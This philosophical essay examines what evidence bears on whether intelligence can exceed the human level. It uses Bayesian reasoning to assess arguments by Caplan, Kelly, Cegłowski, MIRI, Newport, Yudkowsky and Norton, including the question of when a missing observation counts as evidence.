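# Evidential standards for claims that intelligence can exceed the human level

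## What is claimed, and how evidence bears on it

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that would outdo the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Much of the modern debate in philosophy and artificial intelligence (AI) about whether anything could be more intelligent than a human goes back to this paper. People have disagreed ever since about whether such a machine can exist. They also disagree about what would count as evidence, since for most of history nobody had observed an intellect above the human level, and it is not obvious what follows from that.

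An exchange from 2013 shows both disagreements. On Econlib, an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote about a published debate on superintelligence and wondered why one of the debaters had granted that the idea was plausible. He argued that observation teaches people more about the world than imagination does. He added that high-IQ adults typically don't get smarter with age, even if they spend their lives studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. His fallback was "I'll believe it when I see it." A reader named Carl replied that the factors that make one person smarter than another continue beyond the human range. Carl's example was that intelligence varies with brain size, and a brain with ten times the neurons would be far outside the range anyone has observed. Another reader asked whether Caplan would have said the same of the first atomic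 bomb, or would have fled Hiroshima.

Another commenter in the thread thought the matter partly settled already, because cheap chess software on a PC had a rating above 3000, while the greatest grandmasters had reached about 2800. The three people were making different claims, which are compatible with each other. Caplan doubted that a clever mind would make itself much cleverer, Carl described what a brain could be, and this commenter was talking about one kind of program and one game.

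### Six claims

Arguments about greater-than-human intelligence run together at least six claims:

1. **Possibility:** the laws of physics allow an intelligence greater than the human one.
2. **Feasibility:** people could build it.
3. **Forecast:** people probably will build it.
4. **Task:** some existing system beats a stated group of people at a stated task.
5. **Generality:** some existing system is more intelligent than people across the whole range of intellectual work.
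6. **Margin:** the lead over people can be large.

Good evidence for one of these claims may be poor evidence for a closely related one. For example, something can be physically possible even if nobody can build it. The research project AI Impacts illustrates this in *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) with the exact configuration of the water in Niagara Falls over the past ten minutes. That configuration is possible because it has just occurred, but people may never be able to reproduce it on purpose. Nobody can write down where all the water was, and small errors in the starting state would soon grow into large ones. AI Impacts doubts that either obstacle applies to building an intelligence, and so treats possibility as strong evidence of feasibility. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about engineering and needs its own support.

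People also don't do many of the things they could do. Laboratories have cloned sheep and monkeys, and cloning a human may be within reach, but many countries forbid it and there is no confirmed case. AI Impacts expects potentially large profits to motivate people to build superhuman AI, but calls this step relatively uncertain because legal or social penalties could cancel the incentive.

A forecast is not evidence of what machines can already do. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to 549 people, mostly AI researchers and theorists. The median estimate among the 170 who answered was an even chance that, by 2040, a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Chess programs were already better than the best human players at the time of the survey, and that was true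 regardless of what the respondents predicted.

Those programs played only chess, so their victories give little support to the generality claim. AI Impacts (2014) makes a similar point using the example of a microscope. A company may pay more for a microscope than for a worker, which makes it "super-human" in that sense, but it has none of the abilities that people in this debate care about. Even for a single task, the significance of a win depends on the conditions. Good remarked that a chess machine would sometimes beat a grandmaster merely by using a stored opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. This gives 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions and makes memorised openings useless, but leaves the general principles of the game unchanged.

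One can accept that machines or engineered brains will surpass people and still expect their lead to be modest. Eelco Hoogendoorn, another commenter on Econlib, took this view. He bet that superhuman intelligence would come sooner from a genetically engineered brain in a vat than from transistors, and that it would run into physical limits fairly quickly because the human brain is already so efficient. Müller and Bostrom separately asked their respondents how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions, assuming a machine that could do most professions already existed. The median answer was 10 percent within two years and 75 percent within thirty.

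### Intelligence, human level, superintelligence

Intelligence has no agreed definition. In this debate, the word usually means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and people judge it by what a system does. Some people reject the comparison to a human level altogether. One argument, made on the blog The Technium, is that intelligence is not a single dimension.

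Caplan used IQ instead, which is an awkward measure here. Test makers set the population average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15 points, so a score shows where someone stands among other people. They also compare adults with others of about the same age, so a person who learns a great deal between twenty and forty keeps the same IQ if their contemporaries do too. Some of the stability that Caplan observed therefore comes from how the scale works, though it would be hard to argue that adults' raw reasoning power rises much either. The scale also doesn't work far above the human range. The chess enthusiast on Econlib asked what an IQ of 500 would even mean. That score would be nearly 27 standard deviations above the average, and it has no meaning because no human population includes anyone at that level.

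"Human level" is just as ambiguous, mainly because it doesn't specify which humans. It can refer to typical adults, trained experts, the best living individual, or the best human at each individual task, and a system may be above one of these standards and below another. One expert whom Müller and Bostrom approached replied that they could not say what a "typical human" is. The term also leaves cost and quality unspecified. AI Impacts asks whether a machine that reproduces human behaviour for ten billion dollars a year is at human level. It is also unclear whether machines would qualify if they replaced every hairdresser and gave slightly worse haircuts at a tiny fraction of the price.

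If "human level" means being at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first human-level machine would, as AI Impacts puts it, seem "very super-human". Skills are diverse, and a machine will not reach the human mark on all of them at once, so by the time it catches up on its weakest skill it will be far ahead on many others. Superhuman performance in the ordinary sense requires only doing better than a stated group of people on a stated task under stated conditions.

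Definitions of machines at or above the human level differ in which humans they use for comparison, how many domains they cover, and how large a margin they require. Good compared machines with any man, however clever. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, and leaves open what it is made of and whether it is conscious. By 2014 Bostrom had changed the wording to an intellect that greatly exceeds "humans" in virtually all domains of interest, without saying which humans. If the comparison is again with the best humans, a superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds them in virtually all cognitive domains.

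| Term | Comparison group | Breadth | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | Any person, however clever | All intellectual activities | Far ahead |
| Superintelligence (1998) | The best human brains | Practically every field | Much smarter |
| High-level machine intelligence (survey of 2012–13) | A typical human | Most professions | At least equal |
| High-level machine intelligence (surveys of 2016 and 2022) | Human workers | Every task | Better and cheaper |
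| Superhuman AI (2022) | Human level, with no group named | Virtually all tasks | Equal on virtually all, substantially ahead on some |

AI Impacts applies the term in the last row to a set of AI systems taken together, so a thousand specialised programs could qualify even if no single program is good at everything. Bostrom allows a network of computers to count if it forms one intellect, but he excludes companies and the scientific community. He grants that they can do things no individual can, but says they are not intellects and do worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

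A set of programs should be compared with a set of people, as AI Impacts does. Comparing a thousand programs with one person would give the programs an advantage unrelated to how intelligent any of them is. Under AI Impacts' definition, the whole population of human brains, rather than any single brain, shows that human-level intelligence is possible, because no one brain can do every job as well as the person who does it best.

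### How evidence changes a probability

Good held that a rational person should take both the prior and the likelihood ratio into account in every practical inference. The prior is the probability that someone gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly that evidence favours the claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Few statisticians accepted this view in 1950, Good recalled, and those who did were still a minority in the 1960s.

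Bayes' rule joins the two. Write H for the claim, E for the evidence, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. The rule in its usual form is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same formula holds for not-H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)).

In words, the odds after the evidence are the odds before it times the likelihood ratio.

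Two people can agree on how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim and still reach different conclusions, because they began with different prior odds. Suppose a homeowner finds gnawed packaging in her loft and wonders whether she has mice. One loft in five in her street has them, so her prior odds are 1 to 4. Gnawed packaging turns up in 60 percent of lofts with mice and, because of old damage, in 5 percent of lofts without, which gives a likelihood ratio of 60/5, or 12. Her odds become 12 to 4, a probability of 75 percent. Her brother, who lives in a new block where only one loft in a hundred has mice, finds the same thing. He multiplies odds of 1 to 99 by the same 12 and arrives at about 11 percent. Some of the disagreement over machine intelligence arises in this way, and more argument about the latest evidence will not resolve that part of it.

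An observation that is equally probable whether a claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for or against it. A program that consistently beats grandmasters is almost certainly better than they are at chess, so its wins can settle the task claim. They provide almost no evidence for the generality claim, because a program that can only play chess would win as reliably as a generally superior mind. Similarly, the value of Caplan's observation depends on how likely people were to have seen a greater intelligence by 2013 if one were possible.

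People can also mistake their prior expectations for evidence. Good described a well-known trick for selling speech synthesisers, which is to tell listeners in advance what the machine will say so that they find it easy to understand. A prior of zero is worse, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Gizmodo recounts that Good, who did not believe in God, gave God's existence a small positive probability because otherwise no evidence could have changed his mind. Evidence likewise cannot change the mind of someone who is absolutely certain that intelligence can exceed the human level, or that it cannot.

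### Possible, probable, proven

"Possible" can mean physically possible or possible for all anyone knows. Nobody has found a limit just above the human level, but this makes superhuman intelligence possible only in the second, weaker sense that it hasn't been ruled out. Physical possibility is a fact about the world, and people can be more or less confident of it. AI Impacts, for example, concludes that superhuman AI is *very likely* to be physically possible.

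Confidence also falls with each further claim a forecast depends on. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks superhuman intelligence is 90 percent likely to be possible, 80 percent likely to be feasible if it is possible, and 70 percent likely to be built if it is feasible. The forecast that it will be built then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, even though each step was judged likely.

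Proof is a different standard, and almost nobody in this subject meets it. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, the physicist Fox (2024) calls certainty that a machine will do what people want a tremendously high bar, because it requires a mathematical proof from exact descriptions of the machine and of what people want. He is equally wary of confident denials. Prominent computer scientists have repeatedly said that machines would never do some particular thing, such as invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go, and machines later did it.

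Fox thinks no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute. He holds even these views only "with high credence". The case for the limit on computation rests on the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a person following a fixed procedure can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, and he stresses that nobody can rigorously prove it. Both limits, if they hold, apply to every physical system, including brains, so neither sets a ceiling at the human level.

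## Telling a conclusion from a presupposition

Fox openly names the unproved thesis that his limit on what machines can compute depends on. People who argue about superhuman intelligence are often less careful. Some describe how a superintelligence would behave without first giving a reason to expect one. Others assume that intelligence stops at the human level and leave it to their opponents to prove them wrong.

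A presupposition is a claim that an argument doesn't support but needs for its conclusion to follow. Suppose a couple are discussing where to put the piano in a house they have made an offer for. If they take for granted that they will get the house, they are presupposing it. If one of them gives a reason to believe it, such as the seller's promise to accept any offer above the asking price, it becomes an argued premise. "If we get the house, the piano should go in the back room" is a conditional supposition, and it can be true even if they never get the house. If they measure the doorways while they wait for the seller's answer, they are treating the purchase as a working hypothesis, which they act on for now and expect to confirm or reject later.

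The same person can presuppose a claim in a radio interview and argue for it in a book. A presupposed claim can also be true. The couple may well get the house, and pointing out that they have assumed they will doesn't make it less likely.

In this debate the costliest mistake is to confuse a conditional with the thing it is conditional on. Write S for "someone builds a superintelligence" and D for "it causes a disaster". Then

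P(S and D) = P(D | S) × P(S).

Even a book-length argument that P(D | S) is high can leave P(S) unchanged. If, for illustration, P(D | S) is 0.9 and P(S) is 0.05, the probability of both D and S is 4.5 percent. A reader who concludes that disaster is 90 percent likely has implicitly assumed that P(S) is 1. Sceptics can make the reverse mistake of thinking that showing S is unlikely answers the argument for D given S.

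### Four tests

Four questions help to show whether someone is presupposing a claim:

1. Do they offer support for it, either on the spot or in a work they point to?
2. Could an opponent deny it without being ruled out by definition?
3. Would they name an observation that would change their mind?
4. Do they hold the rival claim to the same test?

Either side can presuppose its answer in a definition. If "intelligence" means whatever human minds do, nothing can have more of it than a human mind. If "superintelligence" means the next stage of technology, nobody can deny that it is coming. Both results follow from the meanings of the words, so we learn nothing about machines from them. To show that a claim is a conclusion, it is enough to name an observation that would lower one's confidence in it, since few claims about the future can be settled by a single result.

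### The charge that superintelligence is presupposed

The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which the writer Kevin Kelly published in 2017, lists five assumptions behind the expectation that superhuman AI will soon take over:

1. AI is already becoming smarter than people, and exponentially.
2. People will turn it into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
3. Silicon can support human intelligence.
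4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly says that no evidence supports any of these assumptions, and that the expectation is therefore closer to a religious belief. He grants that they might come true later.

A takeover in the near future may require all five assumptions, but the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level requires much less. The fifth assumption is about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. Kelly argues that thinking alone will not reveal how cells age, because experiments are needed too. That may be right, but a machine that has to wait for experiments could still be more intelligent than the people working with it. The first assumption is about speed. Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that performance was growing exponentially, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him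 that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation, so the levels arrive one at a time. This point rests on the evidence available in 2017, and newer measurements could change it.

Kelly points out that the theory of universal computation assumes unlimited memory and time, so a silicon computer might imitate a brain too slowly to be useful. He thinks very human-like thought needs something like human tissue. But a machine doesn't have to think like a person to outperform one. Kelly himself expects machines to solve problems that people cannot, though he would call those machines different rather than smarter, because he rejects a single scale of intelligence.

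The assumption about limitless growth comes closest to the possibility claim. Kelly argues that scientists know of no infinite physical quantity, so intelligence is presumably finite too. But hardly anyone's argument requires infinite intelligence, only a limit some way above people. Speed is also finite, yet its limit, the speed of light, is about ten million times the speed of a sprinting cheetah. Kelly's charge is stronger against the second assumption. He thinks every mind involves trade-offs, so none can be the best at everything, and anyone who expects a superintelligence does need to answer that.

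Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, used the cheetah for a different purpose in a talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He was attacking Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, and he began with six premises that he thought its argument needed: thinking minds exist; the brain is an ordinary, if very complicated, arrangement of matter; the space of possible minds is large; computers can still become much smaller and faster; an artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics; and it would want to improve itself.

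Discussing the third premise, Cegłowski said that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. Before the industrial age, someone who met a cheetah might have thought that nothing could go faster. Motorcycles go faster, but evolution could produce them only by first producing people who build things. He thought intelligence probably has some natural limit, perhaps at twice the human level or perhaps at sixty thousand times, and said nobody knows how to find out.

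So Cegłowski, a hostile critic, gave reasons for the possibility claim when listing his opponents' assumptions, and he let it stand. He objected mostly to the later premises. He argued that a surgeon can't operate on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery and keep repeating the procedure, and that children need years among other people before they can do much. He also argued that great intelligence need not come with any wish to improve oneself, since the cleverest person he ever met, a former roommate, spent his days playing World of Warcraft. He did suggest, half joking, that a mind much smarter than a human one might be crippled by despair, which counts somewhat against the premise he had granted.

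*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, offers support for the premises Cegłowski disputed. A program that finds a faster way to do its own arithmetic can install the change and restart, which a surgeon cannot do. As for childhood, a doctor who sees twenty patients a day, 250 days a year, accumulates 100,000 patient visits in twenty years. Britain's National Health Service handles about that many in 3.6 hours. By this reckoning, a system trained on one year of its data would have fifty thousand years of medical experience.

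The reply about self-modification is better than the medical comparison because it names a mechanism, and people already update software this way. The medical comparison needs a bridging assumption, a belief that lets people infer what they have not observed from what they have. It assumes that a machine learns as much from the record of a consultation as a doctor learns from the consultation itself, and MIRI gives no reason to believe this.

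Cegłowski also asked his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who make an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming. He thought a sensible person should notice the robes. MIRI replied by applying a likelihood ratio to arguments: a useful argument is more likely to work if its conclusion is true than if it is false. One can mock a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as one who says that 2 + 2 = 5, so the mockery is no evidence against either sum. Showing that a sum implies 0 = 1 works only against the wrong one. MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence of being one, but holds that it matters little once a listener has heard the arguments.

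That depends on the listener. Cegłowski worried that he is too easily persuaded. He used to listen to late-night radio about UFOs and arrive home convinced that one was about to abduct him. If a person finds false arguments of some kind nearly as convincing as true ones, then his being convinced by one is very weak evidence that it is true, and he has good reason to pay attention to the robes.

The MIRI author also named five beliefs and said that giving up any one of them would bring much more sympathy for Cegłowski's view:

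- A machine can become more powerful without becoming kinder.
- More computing ability brings more power.
- It also feeds self-improvement, with doubling times closer to weeks than to years.
- There are strong economic incentives to build autonomous agents that maximise whatever goal they receive.
- A general problem-solver without empathy would be easier to build than one with it.

The list partly shows what would change the author's mind, although some of the items would be hard to observe directly. It does not include the claim that intelligence can exceed the human level, which neither side disputed.

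### The philosopher's fallacy

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, made a different complaint in November 2025, after the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent machines since the early 2000s. Newport's podcast episode *The Case Against Superintelligence* (Newport, 2025) ends with the claim that such discussions suffer from "the philosopher's fallacy". In an accompanying essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he writes that Yudkowsky never explained how anyone would build a superintelligent machine and went straight to why it would be bad news. Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference who spends an hour on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists would interrupt to ask why he thinks anyone is about to clone one.

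Newport thinks this came about through a change in the question a small community was asking. For years its members asked what would happen *if* a dangerous superintelligence existed. After ChatGPT appeared, they began, without noticing, to ask what would happen *when* it existed, until its arrival had become an "article of faith". In the notation above, they stopped including P(S). He says that when he presses such people, nearly all of them answer that a machine slightly smarter than a person would build a smarter one, and so on. He calls this a sleight of hand because nobody has explained where the first machine comes from.

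He is right about the first machine, since a story about self-improvement presupposes something able to start it. His history of the belief is weaker evidence. ChatGPT also gave people evidence of what machines can do, and moving from "if" towards "when" after a surprising observation may be reasonable. The move is a fallacy only if familiarity with the idea was its sole cause, which a single interview can hardly show.

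*In Defense of Superintelligence*, by Dotterrer, one of Newport's regular listeners, objects to another step in Newport's argument. Newport took the shrinking gains from larger language models as a sign that superintelligence was probably infeasible. Dotterrer accepted that progress had slowed but said the conclusion doesn't follow, because a slowdown in one method affects when something might arrive, and other methods may replace it. Yudkowsky had told Klein that he began to worry in 2003, before deep learning, so he can't have been relying on language models. Dotterrer says the belief rests instead on "deeper theoretical convictions", but doesn't say what they are, which is what Newport was complaining about.

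A commenter on Newport's essay, Steven, who described himself as a safety researcher sceptical of language models, did better. He wrote that human brains do things far beyond language models, that they do them by algorithms rather than by magic, and that the same algorithms on chips could run faster and on a larger scale. This argument may be wrong, but it gives a reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level. Steven also asked Newport to say whether he thought superintelligence was impossible or just more than twenty years away, since these are different claims. He added that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, and the sceptics among them expected it in fifteen years rather than five, people certainly should be giving talks about fences.

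The scientists at the conference could also name a missing ingredient, since no usable Tyrannosaurus DNA survives. Nobody has named one for machine intelligence, but nobody has written down the steps for building a superintelligence either.

Newport went further in 2026, writing of superintelligent machines in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that "We don't even know if they're possible." He added that if they are possible, we are still many key innovations away from them. The first statement is an admission of ignorance and supports neither side. The second is an estimate of distance, and his only support for it in the essay is the assertion that larger language models won't be nearly enough. The estimate is also hard to reconcile with his remark that we have no idea how to create such machines, because someone who doesn't know how to build them can't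 say that many innovations remain.

It is not clear what Newport would accept as evidence against his view. In 2025 he supported it by saying that the best coding models had trouble producing programs more advanced than basic demos. In the 2026 essay he describes agents built on language models as a tool that millions of software developers use every day with few problems, but his conclusion had not softened.

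### The human level as the default

The opposite presupposition is that intelligence stops at about the human level unless someone shows otherwise. Kelly comes close to it when he asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us", and why humans can't already be at the maximum. They are fair questions, but asking them gives no reason to think that we are. A ceiling at the human level is as much a claim about the world as a ceiling at sixty thousand times that level. People who don't know where the ceiling is have no grounds for putting it just above their own heads. (Who has to argue first is a separate matter, the burden of proof.)

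Some people conclude by definition that intelligence cannot exceed the human level. A reader of Newport's 2026 essay claimed to show that superintelligent machines cannot exist. He defined them as machines that never make mistakes and that surpass people in every problem area, including deciding the truth of every logical statement. Results in mathematical logic rule out such a machine. He said that a machine that only made fewer mistakes than people in most or all areas would not count, because that is usually called artificial general intelligence. His conclusion would therefore stand even if a machine outperformed everyone alive at nearly everything. Kelly's statement that "smarter than humans" has no meaning has a similar effect, because no observation could then count as a machine being smarter. Kelly, however, argues for his statement at length.

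Caplan, the economist who said he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it, does fairly well on the tests. He gave reasons for his doubt and named an observation that would end it. He therefore argued for his doubt rather than assuming it, even if his reasons are weak or the observation is unreasonable to demand.

### Is there a purely empirical default?

A sceptic can answer that no argument is needed, because every mind so far has been at or below the human level. On this view, the evidence supports expecting this to continue, and any other expectation is speculation.

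Yudkowsky attacks this way of reasoning in *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue published in March 2024. In it, a spokesperson for Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated tells an audience that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 percent of their money after two years, or 20 percent growth a year. He says that new investors can expect the same, and that anyone who doubts this is trusting elaborate theories over observation.

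A character called the Epistemologist separates two statements: X, that past investors received 144 percent, and Y, that the next investors will. People have observed X, at least for the investors who withdrew their money, but nobody has observed Y. To get from X to Y, the spokesperson needs the bridging assumption "if X, then Y", which nobody has observed either. The doubter's "if X, then not Y" is also a bridging assumption, and it is neither more nor less empirical than the spokesperson's.

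The Epistemologist then explains the payments in two ways. Bankman may be investing well and paying people honestly, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money, which attracts still more investors. Early investors get paid under both explanations, so the payments hardly help to choose between them. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten such offers is honest, that an honest firm would certainly have paid out so far, and that a fraud has an 80 percent chance of lasting this long. The likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 1/0.8, or 1.25. The payments therefore raise the odds of honesty from 1:9 to 1.25:9, and its probability from 10 percent to about 12 percent.

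The spokesperson next complains that the doubter's theory is unfalsifiable because it gives no date for the scheme's collapse, whereas his own theory makes a definite prediction. The Epistemologist replies that one coin toss has an even chance of refuting the theory that the coin always lands heads and no chance of refuting the theory that it is fair, yet nobody concludes that a coin found in the street always lands heads. It is convenient when a belief is easy to refute, but that doesn't make the belief more likely to be true.

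A third character, the Scientist, still feels that expecting more of the same involves less theory. The Epistemologist asks whether the most empirical prediction is then that Bankman will pay 20 percent a year until the end of the universe. The Scientist says no, because a nuclear war would stop the payments. He too is using knowledge from outside the record of payments. He then tries restricting the prediction to the context in which the observations were made, but someone has to decide what that context is. For example, nobody thinks that measurements of the electron's mass made before 2025 are useless afterwards, even though they were all made in that earlier period.

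Yudkowsky concedes that for the electron, the best prediction is that next year's measurement will match last year's, because we know of no smaller parts inside it and have no other relevant evidence. But an investment firm is made of people and accounts, and we know a good deal about both. A prediction about its returns should therefore take into account how hard it is to earn 20 percent every year without fail.

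An obvious objection is that a competent empiricist would look beyond Bankman's payments to what investments normally earn and what usually happened to people who promised far more, and would conclude from observation alone that he is probably a fraud. This argument is better than the spokesperson's, and nothing in the dialogue counts against it. But it requires choosing a comparison group. One can count Bankman's previous investors or everyone who ever made such an offer, and the payments don't determine which group is right.

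Others doubted that anybody reasons like the spokesperson. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky compares him to people who infer from well-behaved present AI systems that a superintelligence will behave well too. One reviewer of the dialogue looked for a real person who had argued this way in 2024 and found none. Another suggested *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom*, a November 2025 essay by Barnett and colleagues, as an example. The first reviewer replied that this essay instead works out what the rival theory predicts and compares the prediction with how AI systems behave. That seems right, and it is a reason not to dismiss every sceptic who mentions evidence. The bare inference from past minds to future ones is easier to find, and Caplan's preference for observation over imagination relies on it.

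Laplace's rule of succession is a simple rule of extrapolation that works when the next case is like a random draw from the same source as the earlier ones. Under this rule, if something has happened on all of *n* occasions, the probability that it happens next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the first 98 investors in a Ponzi scheme have all received their money, the rule gives the next one a 99 percent chance of receiving theirs. But the next investor stops being like the earlier ones when the money runs out, which is when investors most need an accurate prediction.

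A more moderate defence of empiricism goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He held that we learn what causes what only from experience, and he distrusted long chains of reasoning because something usually turns up to upset them. On this view, people who have never met a superintelligence should be very unsure what one would do, however good their arguments sound. This is sensible advice, but it widens the range of outcomes to take seriously. It doesn't favour the human level as a stopping point, since nobody has any experience of minds reaching a limit there. Hume also famously pointed out that we cannot prove from experience that the future will resemble the past, so his philosophy gives little support to anyone who wants a default that needs no assumptions.

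### What licenses an induction

The philosopher of science John Norton is an empiricist who thinks that induction, inference from observed cases to further ones, has no universal rules. According to Norton (2026), in *small-e empiricism*, facts about a particular subject justify inductions in that subject. *Small-e empiricism Defined and Defended* (2024), a draft chapter of the same book, gives the example of Marie Curie, who inferred the crystal properties of radium chloride in general. Haüy's principle, roughly that each substance has a characteristic crystal form, justified this inference. An inference from the size of the crystals in one sample to the size of all radium chloride crystals would have had the same logical form but been worthless, because the substance doesn't determine the size of its crystals.

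Norton rejects the kind of empiricism on which we learn nothing from experience except the experience itself. He thinks experience can support conclusions about things nobody has observed, and that astronomy has many such conclusions. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte claimed, plausibly at the time, that we could never know what the Sun is made of. Norton recounts that within a few decades Norman Lockyer had found the spectral line of a new element, helium, in sunlight. So the fact that nobody has examined a superintelligence does not by itself mean we can know nothing about whether one is possible.

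Norton and Yudkowsky both lead to the question of what connects past minds to future ones in the sceptic's inference. If "human level" means the level of the best individual, then by definition no human can have exceeded it, so humans add nothing to the evidence. That leaves animals and the machines built so far. Their record is evidence about future machines only if whatever held them back would hold back future machines too. Skull size or the energy a body can spare may have limited animals but wouldn't limit a machine in a warehouse, whereas a limit set by the physics of thinking would apply to both. The record looks the same whichever kind of limit held animals back, just as Bankman's payments look the same whether or not he is honest.

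The sceptic also cannot rely on a general rule that the record will continue. Three million years ago, before humans existed, every mind was far below the human level, and the same rule would have implied that things would stay that way.

Machines overtook people at chess and then at Go, but advocates who conclude that machines will overtake people at everything else are also assuming that the remaining abilities will follow the same pattern. According to Norton's empiricism, only experience can support a claim about how the world happens to be, so neither a definition of intelligence nor a merely elegant argument can show that machines will surpass us. Norton is most confident about induction in mature sciences, where many well-established facts support one another. The study of the mind may not be one of them, and Cegłowski compared it to seventeenth-century alchemy. A counterpart to Haüy's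 principle would have to specify how intelligence depends on such things as size, speed and design, and hold for both brains and machines.

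## When the lack of an example counts as evidence against

Since nobody has found such a principle, sceptics often point out instead that there has never been an example of a greater intelligence. Caplan relied on this when he wrote about a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky. He took Yudkowsky's fallback position to be that this time is different, while his own was that he would believe in superintelligence when he saw it. He defended his position on Econlib: "When a prediction goes against everything I observe, I see no alternative."

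Caplan's standard is hard to fault as a test of whether a superintelligence exists today, but it is far stricter as a test of whether one is possible. It assigns a likelihood ratio of 1 to all evidence except observing a superintelligence, so someone who applied it consistently would never find a reason to change their mind by studying brains, physics or computers.

In 2010 Alexander Kruel put a broader challenge to the users of LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded. Many of them gave money to the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, because they feared what a superhuman machine might do. Kruel gave money too, but he could not tell whether their reasoning had any basis. He wrote that it was consistent, but that good fiction is consistent too. If someone told him that a particle collider had a 75 percent chance of destroying the world, he would want more than a coherent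 argument. He also asked whether anything could be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees.

Another user replied that there was evidence that smarter-than-human intelligence is possible. What nobody could show Kruel was such an intelligence existing now, and that was evidence he was not entitled to. (Asked for a link to the evidence that did exist, the user said that he only had his phone with him and couldn't post one.)

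The reply is right about the one thing it mentions, but Kruel mostly asked for other things: a list of premises, their probabilities, and a review by experts with no ties to the institute. People could have supplied all of these in 2010, so the lack of an existing superintelligence did not justify leaving them out.

### What a missing observation is worth

The mathematician Cook (2011) objects to the popular saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, and gives the dodo as a counterexample. Nobody has seen a dodo for more than three hundred years, and a large flightless bird would be hard to overlook on an island full of people, so the species is almost certainly extinct. Cook also gives an example that supports the saying, the coelacanth, a fish that scientists knew only from fossils until a trawler caught a live one off South Africa in 1938. One of his readers objected that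 absence counts as evidence only if somebody has been looking. That would explain the difference between the two animals, since hardly anyone had searched the deep water where coelacanths live.

Yudkowsky derived the general rule in a 2007 essay, which the website Read the Sequences reprints. Write H for a claim and E for an observation that would support it. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

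Because P(E) and P(not-E) add up to 1, P(H) is a weighted average of P(H|E) and P(H|not-E) and must lie between them. If seeing E would raise the probability of H, then failing to see E must lower it, unless one already knew for certain whether E would appear. A post on Econlib, where Caplan's also appeared, welcomed this result and gave the everyday example that not noticing your friend in a room is evidence that he isn't there.

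How much evidence it is depends on the room. In a small kitchen it is nearly conclusive, while in a football stadium it is worth almost nothing. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(H | not-E) / P(not-H | not-E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (1 − P(E | H)) / (1 − P(E | not-H)).

Suppose you look for your friend in the kitchen, where you would see him 99 percent of the time if he were there and would never mistake someone else for him. If you don't see him, the odds that he is there fall to a hundredth of what they were. In a stadium, you might spot him only one time in a thousand if he were there. Not seeing him then multiplies the odds by 0.999, so your opinion should hardly change.

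### The time camera

Creationists sometimes complain that nobody has ever seen apes evolve into humans. The lack of a video of this is not evidence against evolution, even though a video would support the theory and, by the rule just given, its absence ought to count at least slightly against it. Yudkowsky explained why in 2010, using the example of a time camera, an imaginary device that films the distant past. If we had one and evolution were true, we would expect to have the video by now, so its absence would be strong evidence against evolution. Without a time camera, we won't have the video whether evolution is true or false.

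Someone who doesn't know whether time cameras exist should therefore lower his confidence in evolution a little when he hears that there is no video, because the cameras might exist and have found nothing. Someone who knows that there are no time cameras should not lower it at all:

P(Evolution | no video, no camera) = P(Evolution | no camera).

Once we know there was no camera, the missing video is not evidence for or against evolution. The usual term for this is that the lack of a camera *screens off* the missing video.

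A fact can completely excuse a missing observation only if the fact itself is not evidence against the claim. Yudkowsky thought the lack of time cameras, which explains why there is no footage of evolution, met this condition because natural selection doesn't need time cameras to work. A commenter jokingly offered a far-fetched exception. If evolution were false and conspirators were hiding this, they would also hide any time cameras, so the missing cameras count against evolution by an absurdly small amount.

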